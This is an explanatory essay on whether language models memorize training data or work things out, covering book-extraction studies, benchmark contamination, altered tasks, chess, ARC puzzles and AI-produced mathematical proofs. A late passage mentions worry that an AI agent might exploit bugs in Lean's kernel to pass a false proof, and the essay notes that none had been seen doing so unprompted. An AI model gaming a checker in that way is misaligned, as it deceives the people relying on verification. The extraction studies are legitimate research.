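These figures do not rank the models by how much they memorize, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4 per cent probably reflects the refusal more than its memory. The researchers also recovered at least 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude, but most attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. They failed to recover a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, as one would expect if the other results came from memory. Recovering the Harry Potter book from Claude cost about $120, much more than the price of a copy.

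The models kept writing when they could no longer reproduce the exact text. For *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 produced no passage that met the researchers' standard, but it wrote a fluent version of the opening, with a pale shape moving between the trees and many of the same events in different words. A system that could only return stored passages could not have written this version. Without the book at hand, a reader could hardly tell which pages a model had reproduced and which it had improvised.

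*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that three leading models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some copyrighted books. Cooper objects that this figure counts any match of five consecutive words, anywhere in the book, in outputs totalling about a hundred times the book's length. In that much text, ordinary phrases like "two cups on the table" will match by chance. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real copying. The study therefore adds to the evidence that models store parts of books, but its headline percentage is not a good measure of how much they store.

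### Copying without being asked

The studies of books tried to make models recite, which most users don't do. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) examined what models do when users aren't trying to make them recite. They used three models whose developers had published all the training data, so they could check whether any passage the models wrote appeared in it. Some prompts were the openings of training documents, and others were ordinary sentences that did not occur in the training data.

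When models were prompted with ordinary sentences, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 14 to 52 in 10,000 when the prompts were the openings of training documents. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the longest stretch that an output shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens. Overlaps of this length, roughly ten words, are weak evidence that models recombine phrases from their training data, because the largest of the three collections holds about six trillion tokens and will contain a great many ordinary phrases of that length. The Wikipedia test also showed that models often write 10-token stretches that were not in their training data.

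In three of four tests, the models copied about as much or more when given no prompt, or only one common word, as when given the opening of a training document. Most of the copied text was software licences, code and templates, which appear many times in the training data. These models had not had the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so chatbots may copy at different rates.

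### Why a full copy cannot fit

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports estimates that language models memorize 0.1 to 10 per cent of the sequences in their training data. Simple arithmetic puts an upper limit on this figure for a large modern model.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a network can store by training small language models on random strings. As with the randomly labelled photographs, a network can get such strings right only by storing them. The researchers kept adding strings until the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

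At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights can hold 252 billion bits, or about 32 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much as the model can store.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because text compresses well. At the common estimate of five bits per word, 15 trillion tokens come to about 7 terabytes, the size Morris and colleagues also give. This is still more than 200 times the model's capacity.

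The 32 gigabytes is an extrapolation, since the networks that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings had at most 20 million weights. Other researchers report different rates. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per weight in its own small models, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4. The conclusion holds whichever rate is right, because developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and even if all 16 held compressed training text, the total would be 140 gigabytes, or a fiftieth of the data.

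A model far too small to copy its training data still has plenty of room for a few hundred novels. The first Harry Potter novel has about 80,000 words, so at five bits a word it needs 400,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, that is the capacity of about 110,000 weights, or one in every 630,000 in Llama 3.1 70B. This calculation only estimates how much capacity the book needs, and it does not mean that one group of weights holds the book and nothing else.

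Which texts a model memorizes depends largely on repetition. If a passage occurs thousands of times in the training data, training shifts the weights towards it thousands of times. Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text after carefully removing duplicates. With enough of this text, the models completed passages they had trained on no more often than passages they had not. The researchers found that models memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and only then began to learn patterns that applied to new text. They suggest that a model without room for each item has to store what the items have in common.

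Morris and colleagues conclude that writing out a training passage does not by itself prove memorization, because a model may have worked out the text or an unusual prompt may have forced the output. Cooper and colleagues reply in a 2026 paper that a comparison with unseen text deals with both possibilities, and that supposedly unseen passages often have near-copies in the training data. Neither side's argument affects the Harry Potter result much, because nobody could work out 304 pages of a novel from general knowledge of English.

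### Why rare facts may have to be stored

Vitaly Feldman, a machine learning theorist, argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a learner may need to memorize to do well, even though memorization can sound like a sign that a model has failed to learn properly.

Suppose a program learns to name birds from photographs, only one of which is labelled "kiwi". Nothing in the other pictures helps to predict this label. In Feldman's terms, the program memorizes the label if it gets this picture right after training on it but probably would not have done so otherwise. Storing the label gives the program a chance of recognizing the next kiwi if the label is correct, but is useless or mildly harmful if it is a mistake. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, points out that the program cannot distinguish these cases during training.

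A program that ignored all one-off examples would lose very little accuracy on kiwis. But many real datasets have a "long tail" of rare cases that together make up a large share of the data, and the program would do badly on all of them. Feldman showed that with data like this, a learner has to memorize the labels of one-off examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how closely the mathematical settings resemble typical datasets.

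Many facts, such as Euler's age at death, follow from no rule, so a model has to store them. The theorem, which concerns labels, gives a better reason for storing a mathematician's dates than for storing a novel. But training rewards a language model for predicting the next token in both cases.

Models can also use stored facts to produce answers that were never stored. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument, proposing that a model that has memorized several rare examples can combine them to handle a case it has never encountered. Claude similarly combined stored facts to answer the Dallas question.

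## Familiar tasks with the details changed

A model that has memorized the answer to a question may fail when the numbers change. A tester can therefore keep the rules of a familiar task, change the surface details and see whether accuracy holds. This is probably the best way to tell whether a system has learned a general method or only the usual cases without examining the network's internals. Accuracy should stay about the same if it has learned the method and drop if it has learned only the usual cases. But an alteration can also make a task harder, and then even people who know the method may do worse.

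### Adding in base nine

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took eleven tasks that language models did well and changed one condition of each. One task was adding two-digit numbers, which the models also had to do in other bases, such as nine. Base nine has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. To add 27 and 62, you add 7 and 2 to make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so the answer is 100. This is the method children learn at school, except that you carry at nine instead of ten.

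In other tasks, the models had to run programs in a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, judge whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places, or find chords on a guitar with a retuned string. A model might fail because it had ignored the new condition, so the researchers added an easy check to each task. For base nine, for example, they asked which number comes after a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

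All four models in the study (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and Google's PaLM-2) did worse on the altered tasks, and their accuracy in arithmetic sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. So for addition, how often people write about a base seems to have mattered more than how close it is to base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

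Literal lookup does not fit these results, because the models still beat guessing on most of the altered tasks, and models that were better at the ordinary version of a task were usually better at the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They also noted that part of the drop may come from the altered tasks being harder, since base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base nine tend to be longer. They added that the gap could be wider for conditions that are new to a model, since the web probably contains some base-nine sums and upside-down drawings.

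### New questions for an old test

The simplest change is to write new questions of the same kind. This guards against contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers appear in the training data. Developers often delete text that shares long runs of words with a known test, but this can miss reworded questions.

Memorized answers can inflate a test score. Suppose a model can work out 70 per cent of the problems of some type, and has also memorized the answers to a fifth of the questions on a published test. It gets 20 points from memory and 70 per cent of the remaining 80, so it scores 76, and nobody can tell from that score which points came from memory. It would score 70 on a new test of the same difficulty.

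In the early 2020s, the usual test of simple mathematical reasoning was GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models scored more than 95 per cent on it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people at the company Scale AI write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. In one, the solver has to work out the price at which Lee must sell six shares, bought at $40 each, to make a total profit of $24.

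The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, and the researchers checked this in several ways. People who were paid to pick out the one new problem from a group of five succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two older models trained on data from before 2021, when OpenAI released GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

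Some newer models scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, the worst by about 8 points. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and the French company Mistral's family lost some accuracy. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's questions also tended to lose more, as one would expect if they had partly memorized the questions. But Phi-2, which lost 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems, which it had never seen. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, lost little or nothing.

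Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that strong models learn to do the sums, even if some test questions have leaked, than that their developers were more careful about contamination. They pointed out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop in score, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Their results were good evidence that contamination was real but accounted for only a small part of the scores.

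### Oliver's kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models. Changing only the names had little effect on accuracy, but changing the numbers lowered it more. Of the 25 models, 21 scored better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation for the lower scores.

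They also stressed how much the scores varied. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst, although the sets differed only in names and numbers. Luck could account for much of that gap. If a model had an 85 per cent chance of solving any question, whatever the names and numbers, its best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically be about 16 points apart. Luck has a smaller effect on real questions because they vary in difficulty, but the spread alone is weak evidence that a model is matching patterns.

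Mirzadeh and colleagues then made some problems longer. One was to find the cost of a 60-minute call at 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents after that, which is $31. Harder versions added a second price cut and then a discount. Accuracy fell with each addition, as it would for most people, but the researchers thought it fell too fast for a system that reasoned properly.

Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem lowered accuracy the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy on such questions fell by as much as 65 per cent, and that of o1-preview, then among the strongest models available, also fell significantly. Showing the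 models eight solved versions of the same question without the remark did not help.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. That may be right, but replicating steps is very different from looking up an answer. To reach 185, a model has to double 44, subtract 5 and add three numbers correctly. Its mistake is in interpreting the question. School problems rarely include a number that the pupil should ignore, and the researchers suggest that training on such problems led models to turn every remark into an operation. So the kiwi test is evidence that models' abilities have limited reach, but it gives little support to the claim that models don't work anything out.

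Models have improved a good deal since. Disguising the names in planning tasks once ruined GPT-4's performance, but it had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro's in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. School arithmetic problems no longer distinguish the best models from one another, and those models now prove open conjectures in mathematics. Scale AI expected this, and promised in 2024 to publish its problems by June 2025 because they would probably be too easy by then.

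### Chess positions that nobody plays

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for fairly recent models. The rules of chess are the same in every position, but some positions appear in thousands of games and books while others have never occurred. The researchers could therefore estimate how familiar a position was likely to be without seeing the models' training data. They made three sets of 500 positions.

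Each common position occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of 2.7 million games between strong players. The researchers made the unusual positions by having a program play ten random legal moves for each side from the start of the game, and kept only positions that were not in the database. They made the random positions by placing the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, and discarded any arrangement that broke the rules.

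Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish then measured how much the move worsened the player's position in hundredths of a pawn, up to a maximum of 1,000. An illegal move also counted as 1,000, since it loses the game.

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning proposed illegal moves in 33.8 per cent of all positions. In the random positions, it and the two older GPT models did so at least 70 per cent of the time. Those figures are for moves in ordinary chess notation. As a check, the researchers separately scored the moves that the models gave as a start square and a target square. The rates of illegal moves in that format were as follows:

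| Model | Common positions | Unusual positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 82% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 28% | 68% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3% | 21% | 65% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12% |

The quality of the moves followed the same pattern. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 did worse overall than a program that picks legal moves at random, except in the common positions. Most of the shortfall came from the penalty for illegal moves. But even when the researchers counted only legal moves, none of the GPT models beat the random program in the random positions unless it reasoned at greater length. The small chess-trained network of Mészáros and colleagues learned the rules much better than these general chatbots, whose quick answers showed only a patchy grasp of them.

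Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 72 per cent overall, 77 per cent in the common positions and 65 per cent in the random ones. The loss in random positions rose from about 16 times the loss in common ones with minimal reasoning to about 25 times with moderate reasoning. GPT-5 also wrote more in the random positions, averaging nearly 17,000 tokens compared with about 3,400. Pleiss and colleagues infer that written reasoning mostly amplifies memorization.

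That inference seems too strong. The ratio grew largely because the loss in common positions became tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that the largest absolute gain was in the random positions. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning played 500 legal moves out of 500 in the unusual positions, none of which appeared in the database.

The random positions are also harder for a reason unrelated to familiarity. The side to move was in check in 54 per cent of them, compared with 0.4 per cent of the common ones, and a player in check must deal with it immediately. The positions with check produced most of the illegal moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 broke the rules in about 22 per cent of the random positions where it was in check and in about 1 per cent of the others. But even when not in check, every model broke the rules more often in random positions than in unusual ones. GPT-4o did so in 52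 per cent of the random positions and 33 per cent of the unusual ones.

Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they could not vary familiarity while holding everything else about a position constant, had no human players for comparison, and did not test other ways of describing the board to a model. They put more weight on the illegal moves than on the weak ones because anyone may play worse in an unfamiliar position, but a person who knows the rules should slow down rather than start breaking them.

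The study also tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, both at their lowest reasoning settings. In the random positions, Gemini proposed illegal moves 51.6 per cent of the time and Claude 72 per cent. Claude's figure is partly due to the setup, which cut off its answers at 1,024 tokens. In 200 of the 500 random positions, Claude began by writing out its reasoning, against instructions, and reached the limit before finishing. Without those answers, its rate was 54.3 per cent. These results tell us little about what either model could do with time to think. The researchers collected the GPT answers in September and October 2025 and the others in March 2026, and OpenAI alone has released several newer models since then.

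### Which training documents mattered

Altered tasks show how far a skill extends but not where it came from. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) investigated the source by estimating how much individual training documents contributed to each answer a model gave. These estimates approximate how an answer's probability would have changed if a document had counted slightly more or less in training.

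For factual questions, the model relied on documents specific to each question, which often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, it tended to rely on the same documents across many problems of one type. These documents showed how to carry out the procedure, for example with a formula or a piece of code, and usually did not contain the answers.

The estimates are approximate, and the researchers may have missed some influential documents because they could examine only a sample of the training data. Still, the result helps explain the pattern in the altered tests. A model that learned to add from many worked examples in base ten can add numbers it has never encountered, but it may do worse in base nine, where there are far fewer examples. It has stored something closer to a method than to a list of answers.

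### Puzzles built to defeat memorization

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019 so that stored answers would be of little use. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, in which a rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, each has its own rule, and the organizers keep the puzzles for the final tests hidden.

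For years language models did badly on the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose once developers trained models to reason at length before answering. The organizers, the ARC Prize Foundation, then released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. They run a contest in which programs must solve its hidden puzzles offline on limited hardware. The winning entry in 2025 scored 24.03 per cent, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent and that three other teams passed 85.

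ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. Leading models at first scored below 1 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by the blogger ddxgz, gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Within six months, one model had an almost perfect score. ARC Prize lists these among its results for 2026.

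| Model | Month | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

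The scores on the games depend heavily on the software around the model. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to save. A second setup, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent without the adapter and 100 per cent with it. Faisal gives the best score in the standard setup as 81.2 per cent, by Claude Fable 5.2. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6.

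So the very low early scores probably understated what the models could do. The second setup keeps a record of what the model has noticed and tried in the current game, and that record cannot contain an answer from the training data. With this setup, GPT-6 Astra also finished 96 per cent of the levels in fewer actions than the median person in the organizers' tests. ARC Prize noted that the model turned the unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves.

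One can still argue that models have limited reach, because developers can train them on large numbers of ARC-style puzzles. The hidden puzzles may then no longer be far from the training data, even if none has leaked. The winning entry of 2025 relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles, and the technical report warned that this kind of general knowledge of a test can lead to overfitting. A defender might add that some strong models still score below 10 per cent on the games. But "lookup" is a poor description of a system that has practised on thousands of invented rules and can then work out a new one.

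*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 contest that was built on an open Chinese model and run without internet access. For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model write programs that might transform one grid into the other, test them, and pass them to another copy for revision. For the games, each copy tries short runs of actions to test a guess about the rules, then records in its own files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. The system scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards. Frieder did not train its weights on any of the test games.

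ARC Prize is preparing a fourth version for early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, since the existing puzzles only require a solver to find and apply a rule that somebody else made up.

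## The Erdős problems and new proofs

Unlike an ARC puzzle, whose author knows the answer, an open mathematical problem has no known answer, so a system that solves one can't have found the solution in its training data or on the web. That argument depends on the problem really being open, and in October 2025 an OpenAI executive publicly mistook solved problems for open ones.

### Ten problems that people had already solved

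Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered across his papers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he decided in early 2023 to gather them into a list, which became a website. According to The Decoder, "open" on that site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

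In autumn 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was trying out ChatGPT for checking the literature. He entered one of Bloom's problems, and ChatGPT found a paper that solved it. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave to work for OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others.

*GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, from eWeek, quotes the posts that followed. Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them open for decades. Weil deleted his post after Bloom replied that it was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that Bloom had not known about.

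The error came from changing "listed as open," which meant only that Bloom knew of no solution, to "previously unsolved," which meant that no one had ever found one. The solutions were correct, so checking them could not have exposed the mistake. Bloom caught it because he knew what the label on his own site meant and because GPT-5 had supplied references.

In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". The claim that it took answers from the internet is fair. The claim that it presented them as its own blames the model for Weil's post, since ChatGPT had told Sawhney that the solution was in somebody else's paper.

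This was retrieval, because a person had already written each solution down, whether the paper came up through a web search or from the model's weights. But the model could not simply look up the answers, because nobody had matched these problems to their solutions. If anyone had, Bloom's list would have been up to date. The model had to recognize that a theorem in one paper, perhaps in different words and notation, answered a question in another. Some of the papers that solve Erdős problems never mention Erdős. Google's Gemini found a passing remark deep in a 1981 paper that settled problem 1089, apparently without the author noticing.

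In the months after October 2025, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, according to a web page started by Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Scientific American* describes most of that help as a souped-up literature search. This is useful work that search engines had not done.

### The first solutions that nobody could find in print

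AI systems also began to write their own proofs for problems on the list. In most of the early cases, somebody later found a solution in the literature, so those cases don't show whether the system worked out its proof or copied it. An easy problem may have one natural solution that several people would find independently, and a model that had learned the standard methods might find it too.

In early 2026 Tao called a different case a milestone. AI had solved problem 728 more or less autonomously, and nobody could find the result in earlier papers. He noted that the system had received feedback on a first attempt, that users of Bloom's site had had to reconstruct what Erdős probably meant, and that similar results with similar proofs were already in print. Most of the problems that AI solved without help at that stage had short solutions using standard techniques. These modest results are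 fair evidence against literal lookup.

The solutions soon became more surprising. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, said the model's proof was from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of the most elegant proof of every theorem.

By the end of the summer, the list had become the basis for a formal test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 significant problems, chosen by Bloom, that were still open in August. A system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. There is little risk that answers have leaked into the training data, the usual worry about published tests, because the problems had no known solutions. A forgotten paper could still contain a solution, as happened in 2025, but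 this is less likely for problems that Bloom considered significant.

### Autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released proofs of hundreds of open problems, produced by an unreleased model. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counted 372 results, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counted 722 manuscripts. OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, an article for the news site Engadget.

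One result in the release was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns optimization problems that are too hard to solve exactly, so programs compute approximate answers instead. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, finding even slightly better approximations than one standard method gives is as hard as solving a huge family of problems with no known fast method. Aaronson picked out about a dozen more results from the release and wrote that any one of them could easily have been "result of the year" in some area.

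Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The model found the proof on 18 October, and a version that a computer could check was ready the next day. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

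On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns prime numbers. If every whole number x had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, there would be about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. The actual number differs from this prediction by about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis implies that, however far one counts, the difference is never much larger than the square root of the number one has counted to, which is a million in this case.

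Literal lookup can't account for these results, because a system can't retrieve a proof that exists nowhere. Proofs did turn up in forgotten papers in October 2025, but those were for minor Erdős problems that few people had thought about. A forgotten proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't plausible, because generations of number theorists tried to prove it, and lookup would require dozens of such forgotten proofs.

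Models can't have taken all their answers from expert opinion either. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation if it could consult a suitable source of yes-or-no answers. Most experts expected that it could not, but OpenAI's model proved that it can.

### Do the proofs recombine known techniques?

Someone who holds the recombination version of the belief can say that the model assembled the proofs from techniques in its training data, so they are new only as wholes. This is largely true of some of them. In September 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI, showed that certain equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) called this a remarkable achievement and said it pushed further an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed.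 In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same kind of breakdown for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that the proof takes one of the routes experts had expected: building an approximate solution by computer, then showing that an exact one lies close to it.

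The Riemann proof also draws heavily on earlier work. On a first look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern developments in two large areas of number theory and geometry. Number theorist Filippo Nuccio similarly said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

The starting point was a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem about polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's method needs a polynomial that equals zero many times over at certain points, which can be tested by differentiating it. There is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had found a simplified case in which a new idea overcame this difficulty, and steered Claude towards the full problem. Claude then suggested linking together a long chain of "theta lifts", a known construction,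 so that each link contributed a small part of what differentiation does for polynomials. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain had about √X links, which astonished Alpöge. The techniques were already known, but nobody had combined them in this way.

Experts seem to have recognized less in the Unique Games proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years and is married to Aaronson, sent him her reactions on the night of the release. Proofs in this area usually rely on a code, a redundant way of writing information that lets a few spot checks reveal errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the model had used some recursive construction to invent "a completely new bizarre code", which was neither of the two she would have expected. She also thought the paper was horribly written, with citations that were often irrelevant. These were first impressions,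 and she suspected a more natural proof might exist, but she knew the field's techniques well and did not recognize the central one. Aaronson also writes that a new method for multiplying grids of numbers takes a completely different approach from the earlier record-holders.

Human proofs recombine known techniques too. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by proving part of a conjecture that other mathematicians had proposed, which Kenneth Ribet had already shown would be enough. People still credit Wiles with working out the proof. Using a known theorem in a new proof requires finding the right one, showing that its conditions hold and supplying any missing steps. A long, correct proof of a new theorem is therefore among the clearest evidence that a system has worked something out.

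### Search, repetition and human help

Automatic checking allows a system to be wrong most of the time, since failed attempts use only computing power. A sceptic may also suspect, then, that the system tried an enormous number of combinations until one passed. But a checker can confirm only that each step is valid and that the proof has reached its goal. It can't identify which of the many valid steps lead toward that goal.

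Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and a wrong choice at any step ruins the attempt. A system that chooses correctly half the time will succeed about once in 10^30 attempts. One that chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time will succeed about once in 170. Real systems can go back and repair a mistake, so these figures are only an illustration. They show that repeated attempts can greatly improve the chance of success for a system that usually chooses well, but won't help much if the system has little idea which step to take.

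The results are also evidence against blind trial and error, which would work best for finding counterexamples, since a single one is enough to disprove a conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis makes a claim about infinitely many numbers, so no single example could have proved it.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and argued that current AI could not have done it alone. He may well be right about that proof, but most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt each, so his point doesn't extend to them. Needing guidance is also different from retrieving an answer. Alpöge's guidance explains how he and Claude found the proof, but it doesn't mean Claude retrieved it, because he had no proof to give.

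The results are less informative about limited reach. Mathematical problems have exact statements, and a computer can check the answers, so developers can give models an almost unlimited amount of practice. A model could be excellent at mathematics and still do badly at work where nobody can say exactly what counts as success.

### Correct and new

Alpöge released the Riemann proof without a paper because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. Mathlib is a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean.

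Checking by readers is less certain, even when the readers are excellent. According to Quanta Magazine, van Doorn, a contributor to Bloom's site, posted an argument he had worked out without AI. Tao replied that he had found a flaw, but after a rapid exchange he accepted that the argument was right.

A Lean proof still leaves several things for people to check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean community blog published the day after Alpöge's release, certified the proof on four points.

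| Question | Evidence for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the hypothesis? | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent tools compared it with Mathlib's version and found a match |
| Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

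The last question matters because people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026, and a bug might let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that some people worried an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, but that he had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and that checker has been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that had a Lean proof, although several results without one had failed.

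Lean checks only what is written in Lean, so a theorem can be true even if the prose proof is wrong. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations did not correspond to the prose proof. This also affects the argument about recombination, because an expert who reads the prose to see which techniques a model used may be studying a different proof from the one the computer checked.

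Lean also can't be used to check whether a proof is new. If someone had translated the ten solutions from October 2025 into Lean, the kernel would have accepted them whether they came from a forgotten paper or from the model. People have to search the literature to establish novelty, and a search that finds nothing is never quite conclusive. Anthropic used both kinds of check on an earlier result that Claude had obtained while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians compared the result with prior work, while Claude and another staff member wrote the Lean proof.

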